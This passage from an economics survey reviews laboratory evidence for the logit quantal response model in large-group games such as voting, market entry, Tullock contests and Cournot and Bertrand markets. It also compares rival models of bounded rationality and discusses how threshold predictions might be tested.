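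### Voting, market entry and contests

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, apply the logit model to four situations in which many people make a yes-or-no choice at the same time: the volunteer's dilemma, voting, standing as a candidate, and contributing to a project that needs a minimum number of contributors. In each case they compare the model's predictions with the Nash equilibrium, the case without noise.

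Among the repeated experiments, those on voting used the largest groups. David Levine and Thomas Palfrey's *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (2007) reports elections with 3, 9, 27 and 51 voters, each of whom had a private cost of voting. Turnout fell as the electorate grew, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. It was below the Nash prediction in small electorates and above it in large ones, and the logit equilibrium fitted these differences well. In a very large electorate, a single vote almost never decides the result, so voting has a cost but almost no expected benefit. Nash turnout therefore falls towards zero, while in the logit model a person with cost c still votes with probability 1/(1 + exp(λc)).

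The logit model makes a similar prediction for market entry, derived in the section on crowding, with too many entrants in small markets and too few in large ones. James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale tested entry in 1995 with groups of 20 and a range of market sizes. The number of entrants followed market size closely, with some excess entry into small markets and a shortfall in large ones. The direction of these deviations matches the logit model, but the cognitive hierarchy model from the previous section predicts the same pattern, so the results don't show which model is right.

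In a *Tullock contest*, people spend money to win a prize, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Participants usually spend more than the Nash amount. *Bounded Rationality and Group Size in Tullock Contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) reports experiments with groups of two, four and nine. Models based on logit choice described the spending well, but the fitted λ was lower in larger groups. If that trend continued, a forecast for a group of 50 based on λ from groups of four would overstate how precisely people choose. Lim and colleagues also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model with logit responses, which includes logit equilibrium as a limiting case. The fits gave some support for dropping the assumption that beliefs are correct.

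### More sellers in a market

Several experiments on *Cournot* markets, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls with total output, found that firms restrict output more when there are fewer of them. This may be because small groups coordinate more easily or because their payoffs are different. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, show that the change in payoffs alone can produce this pattern in quantal response equilibrium. When they designed payoffs that kept the incentive to collude the same for any number of firms, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit. This supports a basic assumption of population games, that the number of other players matters only through payoffs.

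In *Bertrand* competition, firms set prices and the firm with the lowest price makes the sale. Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019) prove in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions* that adding sellers lowers the average posted price if choices follow the power version of Luce's rule, but can raise it if they follow the logit rule. This limits what any Bertrand experiment can establish about quantal response in general.

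A market with only two possible prices shows why. Suppose the low price earns 1 from a sale, the high price earns 2, and sellers who tie for the lowest price have equal chances of making the sale. Under the logit rule with λ = 4, 16% of sellers choose the high price when there are two sellers and 35% do when there are ten. With ten sellers, each one rarely makes the sale at any price, so the expected payoffs of both prices are close to zero. The logit rule depends on the difference between these payoffs, so choices become more random as it shrinks. The power rule depends on their ratio, and sellers abandon the high price because, as their number grows, their chance of a sale at that price falls sharply relative to their chance at the low price. With a power of 1, a third of sellers choose the high price when there are two of them, and none do when there are three.

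The result for the logit rule also depends on keeping λ fixed while payoffs shrink. If λ rose in proportion to the number of sellers, from 4 to 20, the share choosing the high price would fall from 16% to 10%. Both rules can fit data from a market of one size, but a forecast of how the market responds to new entrants depends on which rule is used and on how λ changes with the stakes.

### Rival models

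Most direct comparisons with rival models use two-player games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five models on data from many published experiments. Two were quantal response equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model. In the third, *level-k*, players at each level best-respond to the level below, and players at the lowest level choose at random. The fourth, *QLk*, combines levels of reasoning with noisy responses. In the fifth, *noisy introspection*, the noise grows with each further step of thinking about the other player. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to part of the data and scored its predictions for the rest, and QLk predicted best overall.

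Equilibrium is least plausible when people play once and get no feedback, as in these games. Allowing for noisy responses improved predictions, but assuming correct beliefs did not. Results from the one-shot volunteer's dilemma and from Rogers and colleagues' study of 17 laboratory games agree with this. Few experiments have compared the models in settled populations, where people can form correct beliefs more easily.

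### The largest groups and the thresholds

The largest laboratory groups in these tests had about 100 members. Repeated tests used smaller groups of 51 people in the voting experiment, 20 in market entry and 12 in the volunteer's dilemma. The rock-paper-scissors population experiment used groups of eight. Researchers have also given a volunteering task to online work teams of up to 400 people.

Even the groups of 100 provide little evidence about feedback. When a fifth of the members volunteer, the chance that all 99 others stay out is about one in four billion. Each member is in effect deciding whether to pay 5 or 8 euros for nothing, and the share of others who volunteer hardly affects that decision. The experiment therefore tests the choice rule at fixed payoffs rather than the equilibrium.

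Most of the other experiments have negative feedback, under which the logit model predicts a single equilibrium and modest departures from Nash. The predictions about positive feedback remain almost untested in large groups. These include a critical value of λ, a jump when a subsidy passes a threshold, and a tipping share that separates two conventions. Experimenters have run many coordination games, but often with payoffs that depend on the lowest effort in the group. As the number of players grows, high effort gives the higher payoff only if practically everyone chooses it, so the payoff jumps at a share of 100%, which cannot happen in a population game.

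Experimenters could test the prediction directly with a version of the convention game in which each standard pays B euros times the share of people using it. The critical value is then λB = 2. If λ is 0.24 per euro, as in the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, a group should stay near an even split when B is well below 8 euros and settle on one standard when B is well above it. If λ is 11, as in the 20-round experiment, the critical B would be about 0.18 in that experiment's payoff units. The test could refute the prediction only if they estimated λ separately, in the same group and at similar stakes.

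The group would also have to be large, because ten people at λ = 4 switch conventions by chance after about 215 rounds' worth of revisions, which makes it hard to tell one equilibrium from three. Each group provides only one observation of which convention it reaches, so a test of thresholds would need many groups. Kopányi-Peuker had only one group of about 100 at each cost level.
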